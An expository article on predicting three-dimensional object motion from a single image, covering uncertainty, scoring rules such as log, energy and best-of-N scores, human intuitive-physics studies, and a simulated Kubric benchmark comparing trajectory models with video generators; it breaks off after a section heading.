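# Predicting object motion in three dimensions from a single image, with calibrated confidence

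## The task: from one image to a forecast of motion in three dimensions

In computer vision and machine learning, forecasting motion from a single image means predicting how the objects in it will move over the next moments. For example, a photograph might show a cup standing half over the edge of a table. The cup may stay where it is, it may tip over the edge and fall to the floor, or a hand just outside the frame may push it back. A person can name these outcomes, estimate roughly how likely each one is, and rule out most others, such as the cup rising to the ceiling. How well a learned model can do the same in three dimensions, with reliable probabilities, is an open research question.

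The task is to predict p(X | I), the probability distribution over future motions X given an image I. *What Happens Next?* (Boduljak, Karazija and colleagues, 2025) uses this notation for motion in the image plane, where X gives two pixel coordinates at each future time step for every point in a grid laid over the picture. In three dimensions, X has three coordinates per point and step, so one possible future for a thousand points over 24 steps consists of 72,000 numbers. The distribution must assign probabilities to whole futures rather than to each point separately, because if the cup falls, its handle and rim fall together.

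In practice, researchers use a generative model to draw samples from such a distribution instead of writing it down. Each sample is one complete future, and the share of samples in which the cup falls is the model's probability of a fall. That probability is useful only if the model is calibrated, meaning that events it gives a 90% chance happen about 90% of the time.

### Describing motion in the image and in space

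A camera flattens the scene. Let a point have position (x, y, z) relative to the camera, where z, its depth, is the distance along the viewing direction. Counting image coordinates from the centre of the picture, the point lands at

u = f · x / z,  v = f · y / z,

where f is the focal length in pixels. Because of the division by z, a cup 10 cm tall at one metre fills exactly as many pixels as a cup 20 cm tall at two metres. With the depth in hand, one can run the formula backwards (x = u · z / f, y = v · z / f) and recover the point in space. Without it, a pixel fixes only a ray. A single-image model must therefore take depth from a sensor or estimate it from learned regularities, such as the usual size of cups.

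Depth also affects how fast an object appears to move. Both cups drop about half a metre in the first third of a second of a fall, but the farther one covers half as many pixels. So two cups that look identical in the photograph would fall at different speeds in the video.

*Optical flow* is the shift of each pixel between two frames. It mixes the motion of objects with that of the camera, and it is zero for a point that travels straight along its viewing ray. A *point trajectory*, or track, follows one physical point through many frames, either in image coordinates (2D) or in space (3D). A *pointmap* stores, for each pixel, the 3D position of the surface visible there. *Scene flow* is the 3D displacement of every visible point between two moments. Adding the scene flow to the pointmap gives the new 3D positions. Projecting these with the formula above gives each point's new pixel position,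 and the shift from the old one is the optical flow.

An object that does not bend can be described at each step by just its *rigid pose*, which is three numbers for position and three for rotation. Over 24 steps, 144 numbers give the path of every point on the cup, as long as it does not break.

Finally, 3D coordinates need an origin. *MolmoMotion* (2026), which describes a model that forecasts 3D point trajectories, measures all future positions relative to the camera's pose at the time of the forecast, so later camera movement does not change the correct answer.

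### Forms a forecast can take

Existing forecasters differ in what they output. The most familiar output is future pixels. A video generator can train on any video, and anyone can inspect the result, but the model also has to get texture and lighting right, and a point tracker must then recover the motion from the generated frames. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), a perspective article from Shanghai AI Laboratory, lists physical inconsistency and drift over long predictions as further drawbacks.

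A second option is an abstract feature vector, the compact description of a frame that a vision network computes internally. Predicting feature vectors over many steps takes little compute, but they lose detail and the forecast is hard to check by eye. *VFMF* (2025) makes forecasts easier to check by decoding the predicted features into depth maps and surface normals.

Point trajectories represent motion directly. Every point has a position at every step, so an object cannot vanish from the forecast, and the format suits deformable objects such as cloth as well as rigid ones such as cups. But it does not force the points on a rigid object to keep their distances from one another. Training data are a further obstacle in three dimensions. Boduljak, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *JtT* that automatic trackers label 2D tracks in ordinary video reasonably well, while 3D labels remain much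 less accurate.

Object poses guarantee rigidity by construction, which makes them the natural choice for the cup and useless for the coffee in it.

The last option is to build a physics simulation from the image. A program reconstructs shapes, masses and friction, and a physics engine computes what happens next. The engine enforces the laws of motion and can rerun the scene with a different push, but the program must first estimate from the image every quantity the engine needs. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) explains that generated geometry can look correct but have the wrong scale or surfaces that pass through each other, which makes the resulting physics nonsensical.

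Forecasts expressed as 3D trajectories and poses are easier to check against reality, because one can compare them directly with measurements of a real cup and give the errors in centimetres and degrees.

### Two sources of uncertainty

*Aleatoric* uncertainty is what the input does not settle. A physical system's future depends on its state, meaning the positions, velocities and properties of everything in it, and on the forces that act on it from outside. A photograph shows positions, incompletely, and no velocities at all. It does not reveal whether the cup is full, or whether somebody has just nudged the table. Write s for the state and a for the actions of people or machines in the scene. Then

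p(X | I) = ∫∫ p(X | s, a) p(s, a | I) ds da.

The formula takes every combination of state and action compatible with the photograph, runs each forward, weights each result by the combination's probability, and adds them up. For a solid object in free fall, the first factor is close to deterministic, so almost all of the spread comes from the second. The name "aleatoric", from the Latin word for dice, is a little misleading here because the cup's velocity is a definite number. A second frame would largely reveal it, but no amount of further training on single images would.

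*Epistemic* uncertainty is what the model has not learned. A network that has met thousands of mugs and no wine glasses may forecast the fall of a wine glass badly, and more data of the right kind would cure this. To estimate it, researchers can train several models and compare them. Let Y be some quantity of interest, say the height of the cup after half a second, and let θ stand for the learned parameters, which differ from model to model. The total variance splits into two parts:

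Var(Y | I) = E[Var(Y | I, θ)] + Var(E[Y | I, θ]).

The first term is the average spread within a model, and the second is the disagreement between the models' mean predictions. Samples from a single generator measure only that generator's own spread, however many one draws. If the cup stands still in all of a hundred samples, it may be stable, or the training data may have contained no overhanging cups.

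Boduljak and colleagues stress that each recorded video contains only one future for its first frame. The model therefore has to infer the range of possible futures from similar scenes that ended differently. It cannot just blend these futures, because a blend of two rigid motions is generally not rigid. The same group reported in 2026 that a large network may also memorise the recorded outcome and fail to predict the alternatives.

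### Early work, 2014 to 2019

The first systems to predict motion from a still looked up similar frames in a video collection and copied their movement, which fails when the collection has no close match. In 2014, Jacob Walker, Abhinav Gupta and Martial Hebert at Carnegie Mellon University sought a more general method in *Patch to the Future*, which treated small image patches as agents. From unlabelled video, their method learned how likely each type of patch was to move in one of eight directions or turn into another type (a car's front into its side), and which surroundings suited each type. It produced a heatmap of the places a car might go. They proposed prediction as "the litmus test for scene understanding".

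A year later Walker, Gupta and Hebert (2015), in *Dense Optical Flow Prediction from a Static Image*, trained a neural network to predict optical flow across the whole image. In their example of ambiguity, a man in mid-squat will move up or down but is unlikely to move sideways. A network that gives one answer tends to predict the average of the two, which is no motion. They therefore sorted flow vectors into 40 clusters and had the network assign a probability to each. On moving pixels, the true cluster was among the five most probable in 65% of cases, compared with 10% for an earlier method. The two methods had almost the same average error (1.27 against 1.30). Most pixels do not move, so a method that predicts almost no motion scores well on that measure.

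*An Uncertain Future* (Walker, Doersch and colleagues, 2016) extended the forecast to one second of trajectories and made the model generative. The network receives eight random numbers along with the image, and each new draw yields a different motion for the entire scene. A conventional network that gives one answer came closer to the recorded motion than a single sample did, but the best of more than a few samples came closer than the conventional network.

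All three systems worked in the image plane. *Newtonian Image Understanding* (Mottaghi, Bagherinezhad and colleagues, 2015) extended the task to 3D, noting that computer vision had no reliable way to estimate mass or friction directly from a photograph. The researchers used a game engine to render 12 textbook situations, such as a projectile or an object sliding down a slope, from several viewpoints. Their network matched a marked object in a photograph to the most similar moment in one of these videos, then used the simulated object's 3D path and directions of velocity and force as its prediction. On a 0-to-100 score for agreement between predicted and true 3D curves, the method reached 56, compared with 30 for a network that regressed the path directly. On types of scene absent from training, the scores were 36 and 26. The method gave no magnitudes for force or speed and ignored obstacles,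 so in one example it predicted that a ball would fly straight through a group of football players. *NewtPhys* (Cavada, Paul and colleagues, 2026) reports that current vision-language models still do poorly on Newtonian quantities.

Driving video raises another problem because the camera also moves. In 2019 Qi, Liu and colleagues, in *3D Motion Decomposition for RGBD Future Dynamic Scene Synthesis*, predicted the two motions separately, using six numbers for the camera and a 3D displacement for each pixel on a movable object. On street scenes the average error of the resulting optical flow was 3.65 pixels. The error was 7.56 for a variant that predicted flow in 2D and 8.74 for one that predicted the whole 3D motion without the split. In this experiment, predicting in 3D was better than predicting in 2D only when the camera's motion was handled separately. The system's task was also easier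 than forecasting from the cup photograph, because its input was two successive frames with depth, from which it could estimate velocities.

### Who wants such forecasts, and the quarrel over "world model"

Robotics is the main application today. According to Boduljak and colleagues, researchers increasingly use motion predictors to generate a target movement, as video or point trajectories, which a robot's control program then carries out. Self-driving cars need forecasts of what other road users may do, including unlikely actions.

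Many of these systems are called "world models". Broadly, a world model is a learned model that predicts how a scene will change, with or without an agent acting in it. The idea goes back at least to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that minds run small models of reality. Researchers disagree about what the term covers. World Labs distinguishes between renderers, which output pixels; simulators, which output states; and planners, which output actions. *World Models* (2026), a survey, proposes separating models that forecast the results of actions from those that only generate realistic sensory data. In November 2026, *WorldFoundry* (2026) still described the lack of a precise, shared definition as a basic obstacle to the field.

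*Critiques of World Models* (Xing, Deng and colleagues, 2025) strictly defines a world model as one that samples the next state given the current state and an action, s′ ~ p(s′ | s, a), so that an agent can try out actions in thought. This definition excludes video generators, because they produce one fixed course of events and cannot show what a different action would have led to.

They also criticise systems that predict feature vectors and compare them with the features of the real next frame. Such a system usually outputs a single vector, so it expresses no uncertainty. It can also reach zero training error by mapping every image to the same vector, and developers need extra penalty terms to prevent this. Defenders of feature prediction, most prominently Yann LeCun, reply that reconstructing pixels wastes capacity on irrelevant appearance. The first criticism applies only to systems that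 predict a single answer. *VFMF* also predicts features, but it samples many possible futures from the same input.

A model of p(X | I) is not a world model by the strict definition of Xing and colleagues, which requires the action as an input. It instead averages over the actions that may occur. Which is more useful depends on the user. A robot choosing between pushing a cup and grasping it must compare the consequences of its own actions. A car approaching a pedestrian can't control what the pedestrian does, so it needs the probabilities of the pedestrian's possible movements.

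## What one image leaves open, and how to score a forecast that says so

How widely a forecast should spread its probability depends on the scene, because some photographs contain strong clues to motion and others almost none.

### What a photograph does not settle

The largest gap is velocity. A ball in mid-air can look the same whether it is rising, falling or at the top of its arc. After t seconds of free flight it is at

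x(t) = x₀ + v₀ t + ½ g t²,

where x₀ is the starting position, v₀ the starting velocity and g the acceleration of gravity. Gravity is the same for every ball and the photograph gives an estimate of x₀, but v₀ remains open. An error of 1 m/s in v₀ puts the forecast off by 50 cm after half a second and by a metre after a full second.

A single image also leaves absolute scale undetermined, as with the 10 cm and 20 cm cups that look identical. Video of steady motion may not settle it either, because if the larger, farther cup also moves twice as fast, the two look the same at every moment. Video of a fall can settle it, because it shows acceleration, which a single image does not. Seen by a level camera, an object dropped at depth z accelerates down the image at f · g / z pixels per second squared, so anyone who knows f can solve for z.

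Mass doesn't affect free fall without air, but it does affect collisions. If a ball of mass m₁ and velocity v₁ hits a resting ball of mass m₂ head-on and no energy is lost, its velocity afterwards is v₁(m₁ − m₂)/(m₁ + m₂). The moving ball stops if the masses are equal, continues at half speed if the other ball has a third of its mass, and bounces back at half speed if the other has three times its mass. Mass is hard to see in an image because wood and steel look alike under a coat of paint. Friction is just as hard to see. A block sliding at 1 m/s stops after about 25 cm if the friction coefficient is 0.2, and about 10 cm if it is 0.5.

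Some surfaces are hidden in a single image. A bracket behind a shelf may hold up a load that seems certain to fall, and a ball that rolls behind a box may hit something there.

People and animals make choices that no measurement of the scene's geometry would reveal. In *Envisioning the Future, One Step at a Time* (2026), Baumann, Wiese and colleagues collected 95 varied real videos, all from static cameras, to test motion forecasting. By their count, 80 contain at least one agent with "free will". Much of the uncertainty in everyday footage therefore comes from these choices rather than from mechanics.

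### What a photograph does reveal

One image is often enough to judge whether an object will balance. An object at rest on a level surface stays upright if its centre of mass lies above the area that supports it. A symmetrical cup with a base 8 cm wide therefore tips once more than 4 cm of the base hangs over the edge of the table. Only the fraction of the base over the edge matters, so the forecast doesn't depend on the unknown scale. A cup that stands half over the edge is a hard case because a small error in reading the picture can reverse the answer.

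Posture shows which way a person is moving. A sprinter leaning forward with one foot off the ground is about to land in front of where she is now. Motion blur shows speed across the image. If the shutter was open for 1/50 of a second and a ball left a streak 10 pixels longer than its own width, the ball was moving at 500 pixels per second. The streak doesn't show which way along its line the ball was going, or any movement straight towards the camera.

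The remaining clues are statistical. Cars mostly drive forwards, and people sitting at dinner mostly stay seated. Walker and colleagues built systems that learned such regularities from video.

### How people read motion from stills

People use these clues without trying. Freyd (1983), in *The mental representation of movement when static stimuli are viewed*, took pairs of frames, 55 to 500 milliseconds apart, from films of eight actions, such as a person jumping off a wall. Sixteen students saw one frame for 250 milliseconds, then darkness for 250 milliseconds, then a second frame, and had to say quickly whether the two were the same. They took 847 milliseconds on average to correctly answer "different" when the second frame came from later in the action, and 788 when it came from earlier. The difference appeared in 13 of the 14 students in the analysis. Freyd proposes that the mind continues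 the action slightly, so the remembered picture shifts towards the later frame.

In a second experiment, eight students rated from 1 to 4 how smoothly one photograph seemed to move into the next. Pairs in their natural order scored 2.54 and reversed pairs 2.20. Both experiments had few participants, and Freyd had chosen photographs in which the motion was unambiguous. Her results show that people extrapolate in the right direction when the cue is clear, but not how far they extrapolate or how confident they are.

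Zoe Kourtzi and Nancy Kanwisher (2000) looked for the same effect in the brain with functional MRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity. They compared photographs that imply motion, such as a running athlete or a cup falling from a table, with photographs of a seated person or a cup on the table. The photographs that implied motion produced more activity in MT and MST, neighbouring areas that respond to real movement. In three experiments, Winawer, Huk and Boroditsky (2008) found that after viewing a series of stills that implied motion one way, people saw a moving test pattern as drifting the other way, as they do after watching real motion.

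Other researchers doubt that these areas interpret the content of the picture. Lorteije, Barraclough and colleagues (*Implied motion activation in cortical area MT*, 2011) recorded from single cells in macaques and scanned human volunteers, and attributed the response in MT to simple features of the images. Alford and colleagues (*Transcranial magnetic stimulation over MT/MST fails to impair judgments of implied motion*, 2007) applied magnetic pulses over the two areas, and people judged implied motion as well as before. The dispute is about where in the brain the inference takes place, and Freyd's behavioural result does not depend on the answer.

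Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013), in *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*, showed 13 people 60 virtual towers of ten blocks, six times each, and asked them to rate on a seven-point scale whether each tower would fall. They then ran two versions of a physics engine on the same towers. One started from the exact positions of the blocks. The other ran many times, each time with the blocks shifted at random by about a fifth of their shorter side and with a force no stronger than a light tap. Its output was the share of blocks that fell, averaged over the runs.

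The noisy simulation's answers correlated with people's average ratings at 0.92, compared with 0.64 for the exact version. One tower stood up under exact physics but was so precariously balanced that it fell in nearly every noisy run, and people rated it among the least stable. When colour marked some blocks as ten times as heavy as others, people took the difference into account much as the simulation did. The researchers estimated from the scatter in individual answers that a person's judgment rests on roughly three to seven simulated outcomes.

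These experiments support the idea that human forecasts of motion are probabilistic, but they don't make people a gold standard, since subjects classified only 66% of the towers correctly. Such judgments may also draw on more than one view. In a precursor study, *Internal physics models guide probabilistic judgments about object dynamics* (Hamrick, Battaglia and Tenenbaum, 2011), a camera circled halfway round each tower so that people saw all its sides. In that study, tower height alone predicted people's ratings with a correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.89 for the simulation.

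Psychologists also disagree about whether people simulate at all. *Object geometry serves humans' intuitive physics of stability* (2024) describes a long-standing theory that people learn rules from experience, so that after seeing a half-supported cup fall, they expect that a half-supported plate probably will too. In *Limits on Simulation Approaches in Intuitive Physics*, Ludwin-Peery and colleagues (2021) found that people sometimes rate two events together as more probable than one of the two alone. Counting outcomes in a single set of complete simulations could not produce this error, because every run that contains both events also contains each one. Bass and colleagues, in *Partial mental simulation explains fallacies in physical reasoning*, reply that people simulate only the objects they consider relevant, and a model based on this idea fits the error well.

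Machines can predict whether a block tower will fall without explicitly simulating it. Lerer, Gross and Fergus (2016), in *Learning Physical Intuition of Block Towers by Example*, trained a network on rendered images of small towers. Its predictions were correct in 89% of rendered cases and 67% of real ones.

### Why a single best guess fails

Suppose that a ball sits on a ridge and will roll 1 m to the left or 1 m to the right with equal chance. A model has to name one final position c, counting the right as positive. Its expected squared error is

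½(1 − c)² + ½(−1 − c)² = 1 + c²,

which is smallest at c = 0, where the ball never ends up. A model that answers "1 m to the right" is exactly correct half the time and 2 m out the other half. Its expected squared error is 2 m², twice that of the impossible answer. Training on squared error therefore pulls a network towards the middle. Absolute error is no cure, since every guess between −1 and 1 has the same expected error of 1 m. If the ridge tilts so that the ball goes right 90% of the time, the guess with the least squared error is 0.8 m, and the ball never stops there either.

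Predicting a single value can do a lot of damage even where little is uncertain. Baumann and colleagues used a network to choose shots in simulated billiards by predicting the balls' paths step by step. The shots succeeded 78% of the time when the network predicted a distribution for each small step, but only 36% of the time when it predicted a single value. A third version, which described the distribution as a mixture of bell curves, succeeded only 24% of the time, so a badly chosen distribution can be worse than none.

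### Calibration, coverage, sharpness and ranking

Suppose a thousand photographs each show a ball on a ridge. Half of the ridges tilt slightly to the right and half to the left, and the ball rolls in the direction of the tilt 90% of the time. Model A doesn't use the tilt and always assigns 50% to each side. Model B uses the tilt and assigns 90% to the side the ridge tilts toward.

Written as a formula, *calibration* requires

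P(event | stated probability = p) = p, for every p the model uses.

Both models are calibrated. The balls that A gave a 50% chance of going right did so half the time, and the balls that B gave a 90% chance did so 90% of the time. A is still almost useless because it lacks *sharpness*, the concentration of a forecast on few outcomes. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) describe the aim of forecasting as being as sharp as possible while remaining calibrated. They note that sharpness depends only on the forecast, while calibration depends on both the forecasts and the outcomes.

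For quantities such as position, the usual check is *coverage*. From a hundred sampled futures one can take the hundred final heights of the cup, discard the five lowest and the five highest, and use the remaining range as a 90% interval Cᵢ for scene i. Over n scenes with true values xᵢ, coverage is

(1/n) Σᵢ 1[xᵢ ∈ Cᵢ],

where 1[·] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The result should be close to 0.9. Coverage alone is easy to fake: a model could state an interval from floor to ceiling in nine scenes out of ten and an absurdly small one in the tenth. Intervals also suit split futures badly. On the ridge, the range from −1 to 1 always contains the ball's final position, but most of the range is empty.

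*Ranking* is a weaker property. A model ranks its forecasts well if the ones it marks as less certain have larger errors. If it states typical errors of 1, 2 and 3 cm for three scenes and its actual errors are 10, 20 and 30 cm, its ranking is perfect but its stated errors are ten times too small. Ranking is enough for a robot that only needs to know which forecasts to distrust most, but not for one that must decide how much clearance to leave.

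Baumann and colleagues tested their model by comparing the spread of the predicted distribution with the error at the end point. For errors above about one pixel, the two follow a straight line on a log-log plot. They present this as calibration, but a straight line on such a plot means only that error ≈ a · (spread)ᵇ. Calibration also requires b = 1 and the correct a, which is about 0.8 for a one-dimensional normal distribution if the error is the mean absolute error. Their result is good evidence that the spread ranks predictions by likely error.

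### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule reduces the whole comparison to one number. It assigns a score S(P, x) to a forecast P when the outcome is x. Let S(P, Q) be the average score of P when outcomes really follow the distribution Q. The rule is *proper* if

S(Q, Q) ≥ S(P, Q) for all P and Q,

so that nobody can expect to gain by stating anything other than the true probabilities. It is *strictly proper* if only the truth reaches the maximum. Gneiting and Raftery treat higher scores as better. Most of the newer literature reverses the sign, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), so readers should check which way a table runs.

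The *log score* is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened:

S(P, x) = log p(x).

On average, the true distribution q scores higher than a forecast p by Σ q log(q/p), which is never negative and is zero only if p = q. On the tilted ridges, with natural logarithms, model A's expected score is log 0.5 = −0.693 and model B's is 0.9 · log 0.9 + 0.1 · log 0.1 = −0.325, so the better model, B, scores higher.

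The log score is harder to use on trajectories because generators produce samples, and computing the probability density of a given motion takes extra work. High density can also be misleading. Gneiting and Raftery recall a 2005 forecasting contest where the log score encouraged entrants to put artificially high densities on exact target values. Something similar can happen with rigid objects, because the motions of an unbroken cup occupy a very thin slice of all the motions that a thousand separate points could make, and a model can raise its density on that slice almost without limit.

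The *energy score* needs only samples:

ES(P, x) = ½ E‖X − X′‖^β − E‖X − x‖^β, with 0 < β < 2.

Here X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast, x is the true outcome, and ‖·‖ is ordinary distance. The second term penalises samples far from the truth. The first gives credit for spread, so a forecaster who believes several outcomes are possible does not score worse for reporting them all. Gneiting and Raftery state that the score is strictly proper for every β in this range. For the ridge, with β = 1, the score is −2(1 − p)², where p is the probability the model gave to the side where the ball went. Model A averages −0.50 and model B −0.18.

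At β = 2, the energy score equals minus the squared distance between the outcome and the forecast's mean, so it is proper but not strictly proper. On the level ridge, a model that assigns 50% probability each to left and right gets the same score as a model that predicts 0 m with certainty. Squared error has the same flaw. Values of β well below 2 are safer. Simulations in Maximilian Stock's dissertation at the University of Siegen show that the energy score usually separates good forecasts from bad ones better as β gets smaller.

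Whichever rule one uses, it should score the whole motion at once. Suppose that a cup's handle and rim both move 1 m left or both move 1 m right, with equal chance. A forecast that moves the two independently splits the cup in half of its samples, yet gives every single point the correct 50/50. It scores the same as the true forecast when each point is scored separately, but worse when the points are scored jointly, with −1.386 against −0.693 on the log score and −0.854 against −0.707 on the energy score with β = 1.

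### Best-of-N error and its flaw

Many evaluations of motion forecasts use a simpler measure. The model draws N futures, and only the one closest to the recorded motion counts. In the form that Baumann and colleagues use, with K points and T time steps, the error is

minₙ (1/KT) Σᵢ Σₜ ‖x̂ₙ,ᵢ,ₜ − xᵢ,ₜ‖²,

where x̂ₙ,ᵢ,ₜ is the position of point i at time t in sample n. The reasoning is that a model should not lose marks for plausible futures that happened not to occur. The measure also exposes a model that leaves out a possibility altogether.

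It does not test probabilities, however. Take N = 5 and a ridge that tilts to the right. The chance that at least one of A's five samples lands on the true side is 1 − 0.5⁵ = 0.969. For B it is

0.9 · (1 − 0.1⁵) + 0.1 · (1 − 0.9⁵) = 0.941.

A scores better than B, even though A's probabilities are wrong, because B sometimes draws five samples on the right when the ball goes left. The gap is wider in squared error, at 0.125 m² for A and 0.236 m² for B.

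Under this measure, if the ball goes right with probability q, the best forecast gives that outcome a probability p satisfying p/(1 − p) = (q/(1 − q))^(1/(N−1)). For q = 0.9 and N = 5, p = 0.63, so a model scores best by forecasting 63% when its own estimate is 90%. With N = 100, the best forecast is 51%. As N grows, the best forecast approaches an even spread over all possible outcomes.

Baumann and colleagues' main test allows each model as many samples as it can produce in five minutes. Theirs produces about 2,200 a minute, or 11,000 in all. With that many samples, a model that gave the true side a probability of one in a thousand would still almost certainly hit it. The test suits their stated purpose of measuring how efficiently a model searches for the outcome, but its results contain almost no information about calibration. Best-of-N also doesn't penalise bad samples. If four samples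 show a cup rising to the ceiling and a fifth shows it falling correctly, the first four don't worsen the score.

When Boduljak and colleagues compare their generator with models that give one answer, they report the error of the average of the samples, the average of the samples' errors, and the smallest error among the samples. The table gives these errors and the proper scores for the tilted ridge, and adds a model C that always predicts "right". Lower is better in the first three rows, and higher is better in the last two.

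| Measure | A (50/50) | B (90/10, true) | C (100/0) | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error of the average forecast, m² | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.40 | B |
| Average error of the samples, m² | 2.00 | 0.72 | 0.40 | C |
| Smallest error of five samples, m² | 0.125 | 0.236 | 0.400 | A |
| Expected log score | −0.693 | −0.325 | −∞ | B |
| Expected energy score (β = 1) | −0.50 | −0.18 | −0.20 | B |

The average error of the samples favours overconfident forecasts, while the smallest error favours vague ones. B ranks first on the error of the average forecast, but a model that predicted 0.8 m with certainty would tie with it. Only the two strictly proper scores give the true probabilities a better expected score than any other forecast.

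### Why calibration takes many scenes

A real scene, as Baumann and colleagues put it, is "realized only once", so a single video is not enough to tell whether a model's probabilities are correct. Suppose a model gives a ball a 90% chance of going right. If the ball goes right, that result fits 90%, but it also fits 60% and 99%. If it goes left, the 90% may still have been correct.

Calibration can be checked by collecting all the cases in which the model assigned a probability of 90% and counting how often the event occurred. If the scenes are independent, the standard error of that share is √(0.9 · 0.1 / n), which is 3 percentage points for 100 scenes and about 1 point for 1,000. A test set of 95 clips could therefore distinguish 90% coverage from 70%, but hardly from 85%. A thousand points on one cup are not independent because they fall together, so they count as roughly one observation.

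Comparing forecasts takes many scenes, because the worse forecast can score better on any one of them. Suppose an object on a tilted ridge has a 90% chance of falling to one side, and forecaster A gives 50/50 odds while forecaster B gives the correct 90/10. On any one such scene, A has a 10% chance of beating B on the log score. After about 13 scenes, B's expected lead is twice its standard error. If A instead gives 80/20, reaching the same ratio takes about 176 scenes. Gneiting and Raftery add that scores are directly comparable only when the forecasters faced the same cases, because some situations are harder to predict than others.

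Errors can also cancel out in an average over scenes. A model that is overconfident about wine glasses and underconfident about mugs may look calibrated on a mixture of both. Checking each kind of object separately reveals these errors, but it requires enough scenes of every kind.

A simulator removes the limit of one future per scene. Boduljak and colleagues simulate several futures from a single image, using different random velocities, so they can compare a set of predicted motions with a set of true ones. The correct probabilities for that image then depend on the range of velocities they chose.

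## Experiments in simulated scenes with many possible futures

A simulator can rerun the same first image with different velocities, so a model's forecasts can be compared with a true spread of futures. Boduljak and colleagues built such a test in *What Happens Next?*, and later work on trajectory forecasting has adopted it. They used Kubric, which computes motion with a physics engine and renders it as video. In the test's simplest scenes, coloured geometric shapes fly towards the middle, fall and collide. The researchers set up 16 of these scenes and ran each 64 times with different random initial velocities, which gave 1,024 futures. The model is given the first frame and must predict the next 23.

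All 64 runs of a scene start from the same positions, and the simulation is deterministic once the velocities are set, so the true spread comes only from the velocities. These scenes leave out much of what makes everyday footage hard to forecast, above all the choices of people and animals. The sample is also small, at 16 arrangements of simple shapes, partly because testing takes a lot of compute. Running all the models on these scenes and on 16 more with unfamiliar shapes took about 500 GPU hours, more than twice as many as training the largest version of the researchers' own model.

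### How the model generates a future

The model forecasts the paths of 1,024 points, which form a 32 × 32 grid over the image. Each point has two image coordinates at each of 24 time steps, so one future consists of 49,152 numbers. Training has two stages.

In the first stage, a *variational autoencoder* learns to translate tracks into a code and back. Its encoder takes the tracks and the image and outputs a mean and a variance for each entry of the code. Its decoder takes a random draw from that distribution and reconstructs the tracks. The training loss is the reconstruction error plus a penalty, weighted by one millionth, for codes that stray from a standard normal distribution. The autoencoder is useful because it makes the space of codes smooth. When the researchers blended the codes of two true futures of one image, the decoder still produced plausible tracks. The code has as many entries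 as the tracks (49,152), so the autoencoder doesn't make the problem smaller.

The second stage uses *flow matching*. Let z₁ be the code of the recorded future and z₀ a set of random numbers of the same size. A straight line connects them:

z_t = (1 − t) z₀ + t z₁, with t running from 0 to 1.

The direction of the line is z₁ − z₀. A second network receives z_t, t and the image I, and training minimises the squared error of its estimate v̂ of that direction:

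E ‖v̂(z_t, I, t) − (z₁ − z₀)‖².

To make a forecast, the model starts from new random numbers, takes ten steps in the directions the network predicts, and decodes the result. Different random numbers can lead to a different future for the whole scene.

Squared error doesn't pull predictions towards the impossible middle here, as it did for the single-answer model on the ridge. Suppose the code is simply the ball's final position, −1 or 1 with equal chance. The network learns the average direction of the lines through each point. At the start, that average leads towards the middle. Halfway along, however, 88% of the lines through the point 0.5 end at 1, so the predicted direction there points right. Small differences in the starting noise therefore grow until the result is either left or right.

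The network gets its information about the image from DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels, which outputs a feature vector for each patch of the image. Every block of the network can use all of these vectors. The blocks alternate between relating all locations at one moment and relating all moments at one location. Two shapes that start far apart can therefore influence each other's forecasts, which is necessary for predicting a collision between them.

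Although the test set has 64 futures per image, the training set has only one, as real video does.

### What the three scores measure

The first score is Best-of-N error, which the benchmark calls Best-of-K. For each image, it compares the generated futures with the simulated ones and keeps the errors of the closest matches. In *Generative Point Tracking and Forecasting*, Lu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found a mistake in the original code that makes these errors too large but does not change the models' ranking. They kept the code unchanged so that results would stay comparable. The scores can therefore be used to rank models, but they should not be converted into pixels.

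The Fréchet video motion distance (FVMD) compares two sets of tracks as populations. It summarises each track set by histograms of its motion, fits a normal distribution to the histograms of each population, and computes

‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½),

where μ and Σ are the means and covariances. Over the whole test set, a model could do well on this score by producing the right mixture of motions but attaching them to the wrong images. For this reason the researchers also compute it separately for each image. True futures do not score zero even against other true futures of the same scene, because 32 samples describe a distribution only roughly. They score about 9,000.

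The third score, LRTL, measures rigidity. In the image plane, a rigid object's points do not keep their distances, because a turning cup looks narrower or wider. They do obey a weaker rule. If the camera is far away, a point with fixed coordinates (X, Y, Z) on the object has the horizontal image position

u(t) = X a(t) + Y b(t) + Z c(t) + d(t),

where a, b, c and d depend on the object's pose and are the same for all its points. The vertical position has the same form. If one writes the tracks as a matrix with a column for each point, every column is therefore a combination of just four basic columns. LRTL finds the best approximation with five basic columns and measures the remainder, so a cup that splits or wobbles scores high. A cup that never moves scores zero, so a low score means little unless the amount of motion is also right.

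None of these scores measures calibration, although the simulated futures would allow it. One could count how many of the 64 runs end with a block on the left and compare that share with the share among the model's samples. If the true chance is 50%, the simulated share has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so the comparison would detect a model that gave 90%. The energy score could also be computed on the same data. Neither Boduljak and colleagues nor Lu and colleagues report such a check.

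### Trajectories against video generators

Boduljak and colleagues ran several video generators on the first frames and recovered the motion with CoTracker3, an automatic point tracker. WAN 14B, an open model from Alibaba with 14 billion parameters, had a Best-of-N error of 184.6 without training on Kubric. Stable Video Diffusion, a smaller open model, reached 152.2 after fine-tuning on Kubric for as long as the trajectory model had trained. The trajectory model, with 220 million parameters and no pretraining on video, reached 127.0. Its rigidity score was 14.1, compared with 35.1 for WAN 14B and 30.1 for Stable Video Diffusion. It generated a future in 2.9 seconds, while WAN 14B took more than four minutes. The video generators date from 2023 to 2025, and newer ones may do better.

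Tracking errors may account for part of the video generators' deficit. The researchers consider the tracker reliable because it placed about 90% of points within the standard accuracy thresholds on true Kubric videos. However, their appendix shows that its tracks of the true videos had a Best-of-N error of 191, compared with 114 for true tracks scored against other true tracks. The tracker can't add this 77-point difference to every score, since the fine-tuned Stable Video Diffusion went through the same tracker and scored 152.

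In a user study, 20 people watched forecasts for 16 scenes and ranked three unlabelled models by how plausible and realistic the motion looked. They put the trajectory model first 52% of the time, a fine-tuned smaller version of WAN 28% and Stable Video Diffusion 20%. Random ranking would put each model first 33% of the time. Viewers can judge whether a motion looks possible, but not whether a model gives it the right probability.

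### The same network with pixels or tracks as output

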